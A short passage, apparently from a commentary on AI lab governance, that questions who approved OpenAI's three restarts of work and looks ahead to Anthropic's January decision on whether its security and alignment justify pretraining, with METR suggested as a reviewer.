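OpenAI restarted work on 7 July, 28 August and 1 October, and the public doesn't know who approved any of the restarts. The first came four days before the attack. Anthropic will face the same decision in January, when someone has to judge whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. METR is already working with the company and could examine the evidence before that person decides.
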